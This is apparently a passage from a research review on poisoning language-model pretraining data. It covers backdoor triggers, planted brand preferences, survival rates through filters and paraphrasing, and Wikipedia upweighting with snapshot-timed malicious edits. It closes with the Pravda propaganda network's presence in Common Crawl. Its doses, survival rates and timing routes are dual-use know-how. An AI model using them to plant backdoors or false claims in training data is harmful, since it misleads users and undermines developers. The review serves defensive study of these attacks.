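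Other pipelines have used much shorter passages. Lee and colleagues set their minimum at 50 tokens, which is close to the length of a typical comment. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* describes a test with strings of 13 tokens, although the final pipeline uses a different method. Matching 13 tokens would catch most repeated comments, but the test flagged the whole document as a duplicate, so it could discard a good article because of one line in the comments beneath it. It would also flag pages that share a famous quotation or a standard copyright notice.

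A filter that removes repeated paragraphs, like the one used for the earlier Dolma corpus, might suit comment sections best, since it can delete a repeated comment and keep the rest of the page. It would need extraction software that keeps each comment as a separate paragraph, and it would miss comments that make the same claim in different words. Nobody appears to have measured how much planted text any of these methods would remove from comment sections.

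### Advertisements do not reach the extracted text

Graf and colleagues found that programmatic advertising, in which networks place a buyer's message on thousands of sites at once, doesn't enter the corpus at all. It therefore doesn't offer an easier way to plant text.

The researchers first looked at 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl stores a page's code without running its scripts, and the advertising network fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs them. Another 0.15% were image banners. The researchers could not classify most of the rest, but they found no text advertisements.

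Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the host page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself. About two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions generated by Google, the rest was stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

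Browsers separate frames for security reasons unrelated to poisoning, but the separation stops these advertisements more completely than any quality filter described so far, because none survive, however well written they are.

The result covers only advertisements that a network inserts automatically, because Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and advertisements that a site's owner places directly. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so an extractor would treat it like any other article. Whether it survived would then depend on the quality filters.

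### What happens when a model rewrites the page

Some developers now also train on web pages that a language model has rewritten as clean prose, or as questions and answers like those in the K2-V2 mix. This rewriting is another stage at which planted text might disappear.

To test this, Graf and colleagues planted examples of the four attacks studied by Zhang, Rando and colleagues in documents that had passed the quality filters. They split each document into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked what remained:

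| Planted text | Documents | What they looked for | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that one entity is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The substance of the answer | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 310 | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

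The cause of the difference is fairly clear, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning and change the wording. Triggers, strings of random characters and word-for-word repetitions depend on exact wording, so paraphrasing usually removes them. A claim that one brand is better than another is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps it.

If the rewritten text replaced the original, the overall survival rate for planted preferences would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. For gibberish, it would fall to about 0.0016%. Rewriting therefore protects well against some backdoors but does little against untriggered poisoning. It may also turn backdoors that plant harmful answers into untriggered poisoning, because the rewritten document usually loses the trigger but keeps the harmful content. The document then no longer teaches the model to produce that content only after a secret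 phrase.

Paraphrasing can also raise the dose. If a developer keeps each original page and adds three paraphrases, each of which keeps the claim 65.3% of the time, the model trains on an average of about three versions of the claim instead of one. The competing evidence would multiply too, so the poisoner's share need not change much. But developers often select which pages to rewrite, and a claim on a selected page would become more common relative to evidence on the pages they left out.

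Rewriting may also hide signs that a claim is unreliable. A clumsy comment from an anonymous visitor could become a smooth, encyclopedia-style sentence, with no sign that the article's author didn't write it. Later quality filters might score it higher, and deduplication would be less likely to match it with other copies. These effects seem likely given how the method works, but Graf and colleagues did not measure them.

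Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, studied rewriting as a deliberate defence for fine-tuning data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor. With no defence, the trigger produced a harmful response 74.6% of the time on average. This fell to 41.0% when a language model first paraphrased the training data, and to 30.7% when the rewriting model was also given harmless examples similar to the text it was rewriting.

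Halloran and Bhatt also tested harmful training examples without a trigger, which weaken a model's general tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Rewriting with harmless examples reduced the attack's effectiveness by 55% on average, compared with 23% for the simpler rewriting methods. This is better evidence about untriggered poisoning, but the rewriter's task is easier here than it would be with product promotion, because a dangerous request looks different from the harmless examples. Praise for a kitchen scale already looks harmless, so the rewriter would need information that the claim is false or planted in order to remove it.

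### Does the planted text change the model?

Graf and colleagues then trained language models from scratch to see whether they would learn planted preferences. They used three pairs of well-known names: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The poisoned text, short exchanges that favoured one name in a pair, made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to text favouring the poisoner's choice, and compared the result with that of a clean model of the same size.

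The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs, before and after the models went through instruction tuning on example conversations:

| Parameters | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
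| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the poisoner's choice 52.5% of the time. With 0.001% poison the figure was 63.7%, and with 0.1% it was 71.5%. A hundredfold increase in the dose therefore raised the shift from 11.2 to 19.0 percentage points, which suggests that most of the effect comes at fairly low doses.

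At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the corpus, larger models shifted more. They may be more susceptible to poisoning, or they may have been trained on more poisoned documents. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and if Graf and colleagues did so, the same percentage would have meant more poisoned documents for a larger model. The result would then fit the view that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

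The corpus should contain plenty of competing evidence about the large names in this experiment, yet a small dose of poison changed the models. This may be because little of the ordinary text about Citroen directly compares it with Renault, and only such comparisons are relevant competing evidence. Counting these comparisons in the corpus would be useful, because the results alone don't show what share of the relevant text was poison.

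Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model, a shift of 2.3 to 3.3 points remained, with no clear relation to the dose. Differences this small are hard to tell from chance variation between training runs. At the 0.1% dose, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, compared with less than 15% in the two largest.

The format of the poisoned text also mattered. The results in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which Graf and colleagues acknowledge is easy to filter out. At the 0.1% dose, they also tested a question-and-answer format and plain text with no labels. Plain text, the closest of the three to an ordinary comment, moved the largest model by 18.2 points before tuning, but the change after tuning was −0.3 points. With the question-and-answer format, the change after tuning was 2.2 points.

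The effect may not vanish as models grow. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted product preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the same 0.1% share of poison, and the preferences survived post-training. The two teams used different training data, products and tuning methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. The safest reading is that ordinary tuning can weaken a planted preference considerably but can't be relied on to remove it.

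Both teams measured which of two prepared texts a model assigned the higher probability, but a person asking for advice sees only the answer the model writes. If the preferred brand's probability rises from 49% to 51%, the model counts as having switched to that brand, although its written answers might hardly change. A larger rise that still leaves the brand less probable than the other would not count as a switch.

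Comparing written answers is a more direct test. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes this approach for political text. The researchers gave Llama-2-13B additional pretraining on scripted state media, other state-controlled media or general web text. They then measured how often each model gave a more favourable response than a baseline without the additional pretraining, with 50% meaning no difference. The same method would show whether a shift in probabilities caused by planted comments also changes the answers people read. An important difference from the experiments by Graf and colleagues is that this method adds text to a finished model instead of mixing it into the original pretraining.

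The doses in the training experiments are also larger than their document counts may suggest when compared with the HalfLife estimate. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens. A typical comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 12,500. Matching the 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments, or more than 6 million attempts at the HalfLife rate.

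The gap is wider for planted preferences. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the standard 20 tokens per parameter would take 26 billion tokens. The lowest dose, 0.001%, would be 260,000 tokens, or about 5,200 comments. Getting that many into the corpus would take nearly 4 million attempts, about four times the top of the range that Graf and colleagues give. For the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the same share would be about 1.2 million comments, which would take about 900 million attempts.

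The last figure would matter only if the effect depends on the poison's share of all training text. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, a few thousand comments might also be enough in a large corpus. Graf and colleagues varied the share, and their results can't show which is true for preferences. Their two main findings therefore can't yet be combined into one estimate of risk. Planted comments can enter a corpus in numbers that would matter for a backdoor, and planted preferences can influence a small model before tuning. But nobody has trained a model on the dose that planted comments would realistically deliver and then examined its answers.

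## How much harder is it to contradict a source that training repeats, such as Wikipedia?

Planted text competes with other text in the corpus on the same subject, the quantity E in the share formula. A developer can increase E by upweighting a trusted source, so that each of its documents appears several times in training. Wikipedia is the usual example, and the kitchen scale calculation assumed that the encyclopedia article would appear three times. That was a fair figure for models of the early 2020s. Recent open recipes vary much more, and one shows the average Wikipedia article less than once but allows some ordinary web pages to appear seven times.

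### How often training repeats a source

The average number of passes that training makes over a source is

passes = share of the mix × total training tokens / size of the source

For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, Wikipedia supplied 3% of a 300-billion-token mix and held about 3 billion tokens, so

0.03 × 300 billion / 3 billion = 3

OpenAI reports 3.4, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the inputs above. GPT-3's training made only 0.44 passes over its filtered web crawl, so a Wikipedia article counted nearly eight times as much as a web page of the same length. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, contained English Wikipedia three times, and Meta trained its first LLaMA models (2023) on about 2.5 passes over their Wikipedia text.

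A source's share of the training data is a poor guide to how often training repeats it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile. Adding web text lowers Wikipedia's share, but the number of times a model trains on Wikipedia depends on how many times developers choose to include it.

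### What recent open recipes repeat

*Olmo 3* gives the size of each source before and after mixing, from which we can calculate the average number of passes in pretraining:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
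| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
| Other web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |

Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents available and 0.04% of the tokens in the mix. The recipe upweights mathematics and code, but a Wikipedia article gets only about 1.2 times the weight of an average web page. The developers' view is that a small source can have little effect in pretraining, even if it is valuable, and that they should save it for a later stage. (The web crawl may also contain copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, which this calculation leaves out.)

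Individual web pages vary widely around the average of 0.55. The developers sort the pages on each topic into 20 bands by quality classifier score, then drop the lowest bands and repeat the highest up to seven times. In their published example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times, about ten times as often as the average Wikipedia article. In their experiments, this method gave better results than keeping one copy of every page above a quality threshold.

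How often a page on kitchen equipment would be repeated depends on how much text the developers took from its topic. They used small trial models to set each topic's share, and the resulting mix strongly favours science and software. If a topic's share is small, even pages in its top band may be repeated fewer than seven times. An advertisement written as a good buying guide would be repeated as often as an independent guide in the same topic and band.

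Reference text makes up a larger share of midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected material. Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens includes 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions and answers that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages, though it contains no raw Wikipedia text. All of pretraining included only 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

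The previous generation of these models used Wikipedia text directly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three midtraining mixes:

| Size of the mix | Passes over Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Their share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 1 | 7.11% |
| 100 billion tokens | 1 | 3.57% |
| 300 billion tokens | 4 | 4.86% |

Total exposure also includes the passes from pretraining. *OLMo 2 32B*, an announcement from Ai2, which develops the models, reports one pass over the pretraining mix for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 for the 13-billion one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) puts Wikipedia at less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens, which is consistent with the mix containing it once. The 7-billion model would then have made two passes over Wikipedia in total, and the 13-billion model about 5.3 when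 trained on the largest midtraining mix.

The timing of these passes may also matter. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. If ordinary facts fade in the same way, an article should influence the model more in midtraining than early in pretraining, because less training comes afterward.

### How many pages balance one article?

Suppose training shows an encyclopedia article of *a* tokens *w* times, and shows each surviving promotional page, of *b* tokens, once. The two sides have equal exposure when the number of promotional pages is

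n = w × a / b

The table gives *n* for different lengths, rounded to one decimal place:

| Passes over the article (*w*) | 500-token article, 500-token pages | 2,000-token article, 500-token pages | 500-token article, 50-token comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3.4 (GPT-3) | 3.4 | 13.6 | 34 |
| 5.3 (OLMo 2 with the largest midtraining mix) | 5.3 | 21.2 | 53 |

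In the data pool behind Olmo 3, documents from Wikipedia or Wikibooks are shorter on average than web pages, at about 550 tokens compared with about 840. At these lengths, one web page shown once supplies more training tokens than an article shown 0.68 times on average, and four web pages shown once each supply more than an article shown 5.3 times.

Repetition of one article therefore makes a modest difference, and its importance depends on how much other competing text there is. In the kitchen scale example, ten promotional pages of 500 tokens survive, against 40 independent pages and one article of the same length. The company's share changes as follows:

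| Passes over the article | Share with 40 independent pages | Share with no independent pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 20% | 94% |
| 3 | 19% | 77% |
| 5.3 | 18% | 65% |
| 7 | 18% | 59% |

Even seven passes barely change the share when there are 40 independent pages. Repetition changes it much more when there are none, but the company still supplies most of the text.

These figures also overstate the article's competing evidence, because they count all of its tokens. If the company claims that its scale is accurate to a tenth of a gram, only the article's sentences about accuracy contradict that directly. Those sentences might total 50 tokens, or 150 over three passes. One promotional page that repeats the claim in several paragraphs could contain as many.

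### Does a model learn in proportion to exposure?

Models generally learn a fact better when it appears more often in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares the estimated frequency of facts in a training corpus with how reliably a model recalls them. Across languages, the model was more likely to answer correctly about frequent facts, and this relationship appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger.

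The same amount of text can still have different effects on different questions. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models more readily recognise a fact when its subject is common in the training data and its object is rare than when the same fact is stated in reverse. A model might accept that a famous retailer sells an obscure scale but fail to recognise that the scale is sold by the retailer, a difference that counting tokens about the scale would not reveal.

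Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much repetition a model needs to store facts efficiently. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits each model had stored. Models could store about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit per parameter after 100. Any text that conveys the fact counts as an exposure, whatever its wording.

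Three or five passes over one article are very few by this standard. But Allen-Zhu and Li note that a single pass over Wikipedia might present a fact such as the capital of the United States 1,000 times, because many articles mention it. Upweighting Wikipedia therefore reinforces widely repeated facts much more than a detail found in one article about a small company. The experiment measured how many facts a model can store when it is near its capacity, so it does not show that any single fact needs 100 exposures.

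Gu and colleagues found that training on facts many times may have little effect if those facts make up too small a share of the training data. They mixed invented biographies with educational web text and varied the biographies' share. A 70-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 320,000 people recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people stayed near zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

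Longer training did not help. With the share at 20%, both models still recalled almost nothing after the smaller one had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model reduces its prediction errors most by storing whatever is most useful per unit of capacity, and at a low share, general patterns in web text are more useful than facts about one person. The threshold falls as models grow, but the researchers saw a similar jump in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

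This result is compatible with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of documents can create a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A backdoor is one simple pattern, while the biographies contained over a million separate facts. A poisoning campaign about one product is closer to the backdoor in this respect, because it repeats a few claims many times.

Both of Gu and colleagues' remedies make a model see each fact more often. The first trains on a random part of the biographies, so that each remaining fact appears more often. The second adds compact rewrites, so that the same number of tokens repeats each fact more times. Both helped, including with real biographies from Wikipedia. A promotional campaign is concentrated in a similar way, whereas an encyclopedia spreads its tokens over millions of subjects. This suggests that the campaign could have an advantage if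 a model saw the same number of tokens from each source. However, the experiment is weak evidence about which product a model would prefer, because it tested facts and included no contradictory claims.

The number of separate documents may matter too. An article shown five times repeats the same words, while five independent pages differ in wording and detail. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested a related question by putting conflicting documents into a model's prompt. The effect of each addition shrank faster for paraphrases of a document than for distinct documents. If training works similarly, an article shown five times has less effect than five independent articles, and the values of *n* above overstate the protection. A poisoning campaign that uses only a few templates would also have less effect than its number of documents suggests.

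### Does a model learn to trust some sources more?

The calculation weights every token equally. If a model learned during training that Wikipedia is more reliable than advertising, one article could outweigh many promotional pages. But standard pretraining gives the model a page's text without its URL, so the model would have to recognise the source from the text's style or content.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how marking a source affects what a model learns from it. They made one-eighth of the training tokens useful biographies, each seen 100 times, and drew the rest from biographies of so many other people that few appeared even once. This junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model could store by a factor of 20. When they put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss was only a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures to each useful biography, the loss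 disappeared. They compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which domains deserve more of its capacity.

In another experiment, junk that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did not reduce the model's useful knowledge at all. This suggests that a mass-produced campaign wouldn't stop a model from learning about other subjects, but the experiment didn't test repeated text that contradicts the useful text.

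Experiments with real web pages support part of this account:

- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each page's full address before its text matched the benchmark average of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference.
- *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds a similar gain from other labels, provided they are fine-grained.
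- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that models with such labels may learn to prioritise useful sources, but offers this only as a preliminary hypothesis.

All three measure how efficiently a model learns. A model could learn faster from labelled text and still believe a frequently repeated advertisement.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether a model trusts some sources more than others. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, along with questions and answers about those names. One random tag marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that did not. The model was then trained on new statements, some with each tag,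 but without questions and answers. Afterwards, it was better at answering questions about the names introduced with the reliable tag, so the tag's past reliability had changed how much the model learned from new text.

The effect was small, first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and grew with model size. It also remains unexplained why the model, when asked directly whom a name stood for, did better with names introduced by a completely new tag than with names introduced by the reliable one. A tag that always indicates reliability is also an easier signal than anything on the open web, where a promotional page can copy an encyclopedia's style. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models facing conflicting knowledge followed the more formal or better-written text, which would help well-written promotion.

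More studies have examined conflicts inside a prompt, where a model reads several documents before answering. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models and found that they prefer information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that no tested model consistently chose the reliable source when two documents conflicted, even when explicitly told to ignore the unreliable one, though reasoning models did better than others.

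The sources and the conflict between them are much easier to see in a prompt than in pretraining, where the two claims may be billions of tokens apart. If repetition can overcome a stated preference for credible sources even in a prompt, it would be unwise to assume that training gives Wikipedia a large hidden advantage. No published study appears to have pretrained models on contradictory claims from sources with different repetition rates. Such a study could train a model on one claim in a single article repeated *w* times and the opposite claim in *w* separate pages, then compare the model's answers.

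### Pages that pass a strict filter gain weight

A developer can also repeat an entire filtered web corpus, which upweights every page that passed the filter. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared training on RefinedWeb with training on only the 10% of its documents that the DCLM classifier scored highest. Ten passes over the smaller corpus produced better models than one pass over the larger one, with the same total number of training tokens.

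This required a change to weight decay, a setting that discourages a model's parameters from growing large. In models with 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes gave an average benchmark score of 0.489 with the usual setting and 0.523 with double that setting. A single pass over enough fresh text of the same quality scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score, but by less than using the lower-quality text did.

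For a poisoner, this policy raises the stakes of passing the filter. If the filter keeps a share *f* of the text and training repeats the result 1/*f* times, the average exposure of a type of page is its own survival rate divided by *f*. The retention rates from Wettig and colleagues, whose selections kept about 15% of all text, give these averages:

| Type of page | Average exposure after DCLM selection | Average exposure after FineWeb-Edu selection |
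|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Comment sections | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Listicles | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| User reviews | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Product pages | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A strict filter can thus upweight encyclopedia-style text without treating Wikipedia specially. It also reduces the total exposure of ordinary product pages, even after the pages that pass are repeated. But these effects are averages over pages that pass and fail. Any page that passes, including a promotional guide, appears between six and seven times, while a genuine review that fails is left out.

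Fang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of individual documents. They ranked each document by its classifier score and by its number of duplicates, and used the worse of the two ranks. A promotional page with thousands of copies would gain little from this rule if the classifier scored it poorly. For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, using one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents worked best when there were 3.8 trillion tokens to choose from. When there were only 280 billion, repeating the highest-ranked documents and including fewer copies of those below them worked better. Developers who need more text than a strict filter leaves therefore have a good reason to repeat the best-scoring pages.

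### What an encyclopedia article leaves out

Most products have no encyclopedia article for upweighting to repeat. New products may lack one in the training data even if they have one online. Olmo 3 uses copies of Wikipedia and Wikibooks from March 2023, while its web crawl runs to the end of 2024. If a company launched a scale in early 2024, the pool could contain hundreds of web pages about it, but any Wikipedia article about it would be too recent for the March 2023 copy. A developer can fix this by using a newer copy.

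Even a long, current article may contain nothing about which product is better. An article on the scale's maker might give its founding date, owners and main factories. That would contradict a false claim about where the company makes its scales, but it wouldn't give a model evidence on whether to recommend the company's scale over a rival. Such evidence is in reviews and comparisons, which are rarely among the sources that developers repeat.

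The biography experiments test whether a model recalls facts with one correct answer, such as a birthplace or an employer, so we can learn little from them about preferences between companies. Graf and colleagues planted such preferences, for example between Boeing and Airbus, and extensive general coverage of both companies did not prevent a shift before instruction tuning.

### Poisoned text in a repeated source

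Upweighting also repeats any false or promotional text that gets into the trusted source. If a Wikipedia article contains a 40-token false sentence when a developer downloads it, 5.3 passes over Wikipedia turn that sentence into 212 training tokens. This is a tiny dose compared with those in the poisoning experiments, but it may be most of what the corpus contains about an obscure fact.

Later stages can increase the dose of an altered passage. For example, the Olmo 3 midtraining data includes questions and answers that a language model wrote from existing passages, and an altered passage could be repeated in this way. Trusted sources may also get less screening. *Olmo 3* describes removing Wikipedia's formatting and dropping documents of 25 words or fewer, but mentions no quality classifier for this source.

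Wikipedia's main protection is its editors, who usually reverse malicious edits within minutes. But training data comes from snapshots of the site, and an edit that is present when a snapshot records the page stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that at least 6.5% of malicious edits could have entered a snapshot if someone had timed them well. They made no such edits themselves and reported the weakness to Wikipedia. Their estimate assumes that editors would respond at their usual speed, but editors might notice a large wave of edits sooner.

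A claim can stay in Wikipedia much longer if it appears to have a source. CheckFirst, which investigates online manipulation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Wikipedia for links to a group of several hundred websites that republish Russian news, social media posts and Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* reports more than 1,900 links across 44 language versions, mostly in Russian (922 entries) and Ukrainian (580 articles).

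Links to a mass-publishing network can enter a trusted source in large numbers, but the count does not measure how many false claims came with them. Some of the linked pages may support accurate statements, and an article about propaganda may link to an example of it. The effect on a model also depends on which language editions its developer includes. Olmo 3, for instance, uses only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. If a false claim remains in an article, removing the formatting may also remove the link, so the model would learn the claim without its source.

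Carlini and colleagues recommend two defences for snapshots. Wikipedia could record articles in a random order, which would make it harder to time an edit. It could also hold back recent edits for a period and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing the snapshot. The second defence would remove most short-lived vandalism, but it would do little about a misleading sentence that no editor has noticed or that editors accept because it cites a source.

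## What do real mass-publishing campaigns show?

The best-documented attempt to influence language models by mass publishing is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. Researchers have found tens of thousands of its pages in Common Crawl, but have not established how many remain after curation or whether those pages change a model's answers. The evidence is stronger for state-controlled news, which appears in training data in much larger amounts.

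### What the Pravda network publishes

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about one every nine seconds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) puts the total since 2014 at more than 6 million, which means much of the output is recent. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* describes the sites as so hard for people to use that their main purpose seemed to be automated spread.

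Most of the Pravda network's articles are copies of Russian news and Telegram posts, which the network automatically reuses for several regions, according to *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). *Russia’s Pravda Network*, by the British security institute BISI, adds that the network translates them with software.

Deduplication should remove far more same-language copies than translations. If 50 sites post the same English article, MinHash should find most of the copies, and their simultaneous appearance could also help to detect the campaign. A translation shares almost no word sequences with the original, so MinHash treats it as a new document. A story published in 40 languages could therefore leave 40 documents in a multilingual corpus but only one in an English corpus.

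### How many pages reach the crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026, counted pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site grew much faster than the number of archived pages, so the archive holds only part of it. Dividing 40,000 by 3.6 million wouldn't give a capture rate, because the 40,000 pages come from one site and the 3.6 million figure covers the whole network.

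Brandizzi reports a far higher count in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 web domains that earlier investigators had linked to the network. He found 3,783 documents for 2013, 879,992 for 2020 and 1,966,501 for 2024.

It is doubtful that most of these documents come from the network. DFRLab dates the country-specific sites to the summer of 2023, yet Brandizzi found nearly 880,000 documents for 2020. About 34% of his documents are in Ukrainian and another 34% in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia each have a well-known news outlet with "Pravda" in its name, whose pages would produce this pattern if their addresses were on his list. Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the documents to be hardcore propaganda, based on their similarity to a set of typical phrases. Applied to 2024, that share would be about 53,000 documents. He left out English because he lacked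 the computing power.

Brandizzi's check of Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, is the closest thing here to a count after curation:

| What was counted | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published in 2024 | Whole network | Over 3.6 million |
| Pages in Common Crawl by November 2025 (DFRLab) | English-language site | About 40,000 |
| Pages in Common Crawl for 2024 (Brandizzi) | 306 domains, English left out | 1,966,501 |
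| Documents in Nemotron's low-quality part (Brandizzi) | Same list of domains | 6,920, or 2 per million |
| Documents in Nemotron's high-quality part (Brandizzi) | Same list of domains | 21,998, or 30 per million |

Brandizzi suggests that the higher rate in the high-quality part means filters are bad at detecting subtle propaganda. It could also mean that his list includes ordinary newspapers, whose articles should get high scores from a quality classifier. He doesn't say which languages the Nemotron count covers, so we can't compare it with his Common Crawl count to get a survival rate.

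Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that FineWeb's filters kept 33.2% of ordinary pages that had passed a language check. At that rate, roughly 13,000 of the English site's 40,000 pages would survive, before any removal of near-duplicates. News articles may pass more or less often than ordinary pages, so the real number could be quite different.

The network republishes news on many subjects, so even 13,000 pages would not all be about one claim. If 1% of them repeated the same false story, that story would have 130 documents. DFRLab cites the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues as a reason for concern, but those documents planted a backdoor with no competing text, while a false story about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a great deal of other reporting.

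### What one model could recite

DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's articles existed, so they used material from other operations:

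| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China PR firms | Empty page shells | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, in the reported cases |

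Like the automated advertisements that Graf and colleagues studied, the Glassbridge news pages failed because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

The contrast between the RT article and Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. DFRLab correctly concludes that a page in Common Crawl won't necessarily be in a model's training data, but the test can't establish whether Meta removed the Reliable Russian News pages. A model usually needs several exposures to memorise a text, and those 10,000 pages may have been mostly different articles that each appeared once in training. The RT article had at least 17 captures and may also have appeared on other sites. If the developer deduplicated each snapshot separately, several copies could have survived.

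Recitation is also weak evidence of influence. A model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence may still call the article's claim false when asked about it. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference, so DFRLab's warning that only a full retrain can fix a model that has absorbed such text is too strong.

### Scripted news in Chinese

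*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) provides much better evidence that coordinated text survives curation. Waight, Yang and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus whose builders had already cleaned and deduplicated it.

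Waight and colleagues counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. For two documents that each contain *n* different sequences, with *m* in common and no repeats, this similarity is

cosine = m / n

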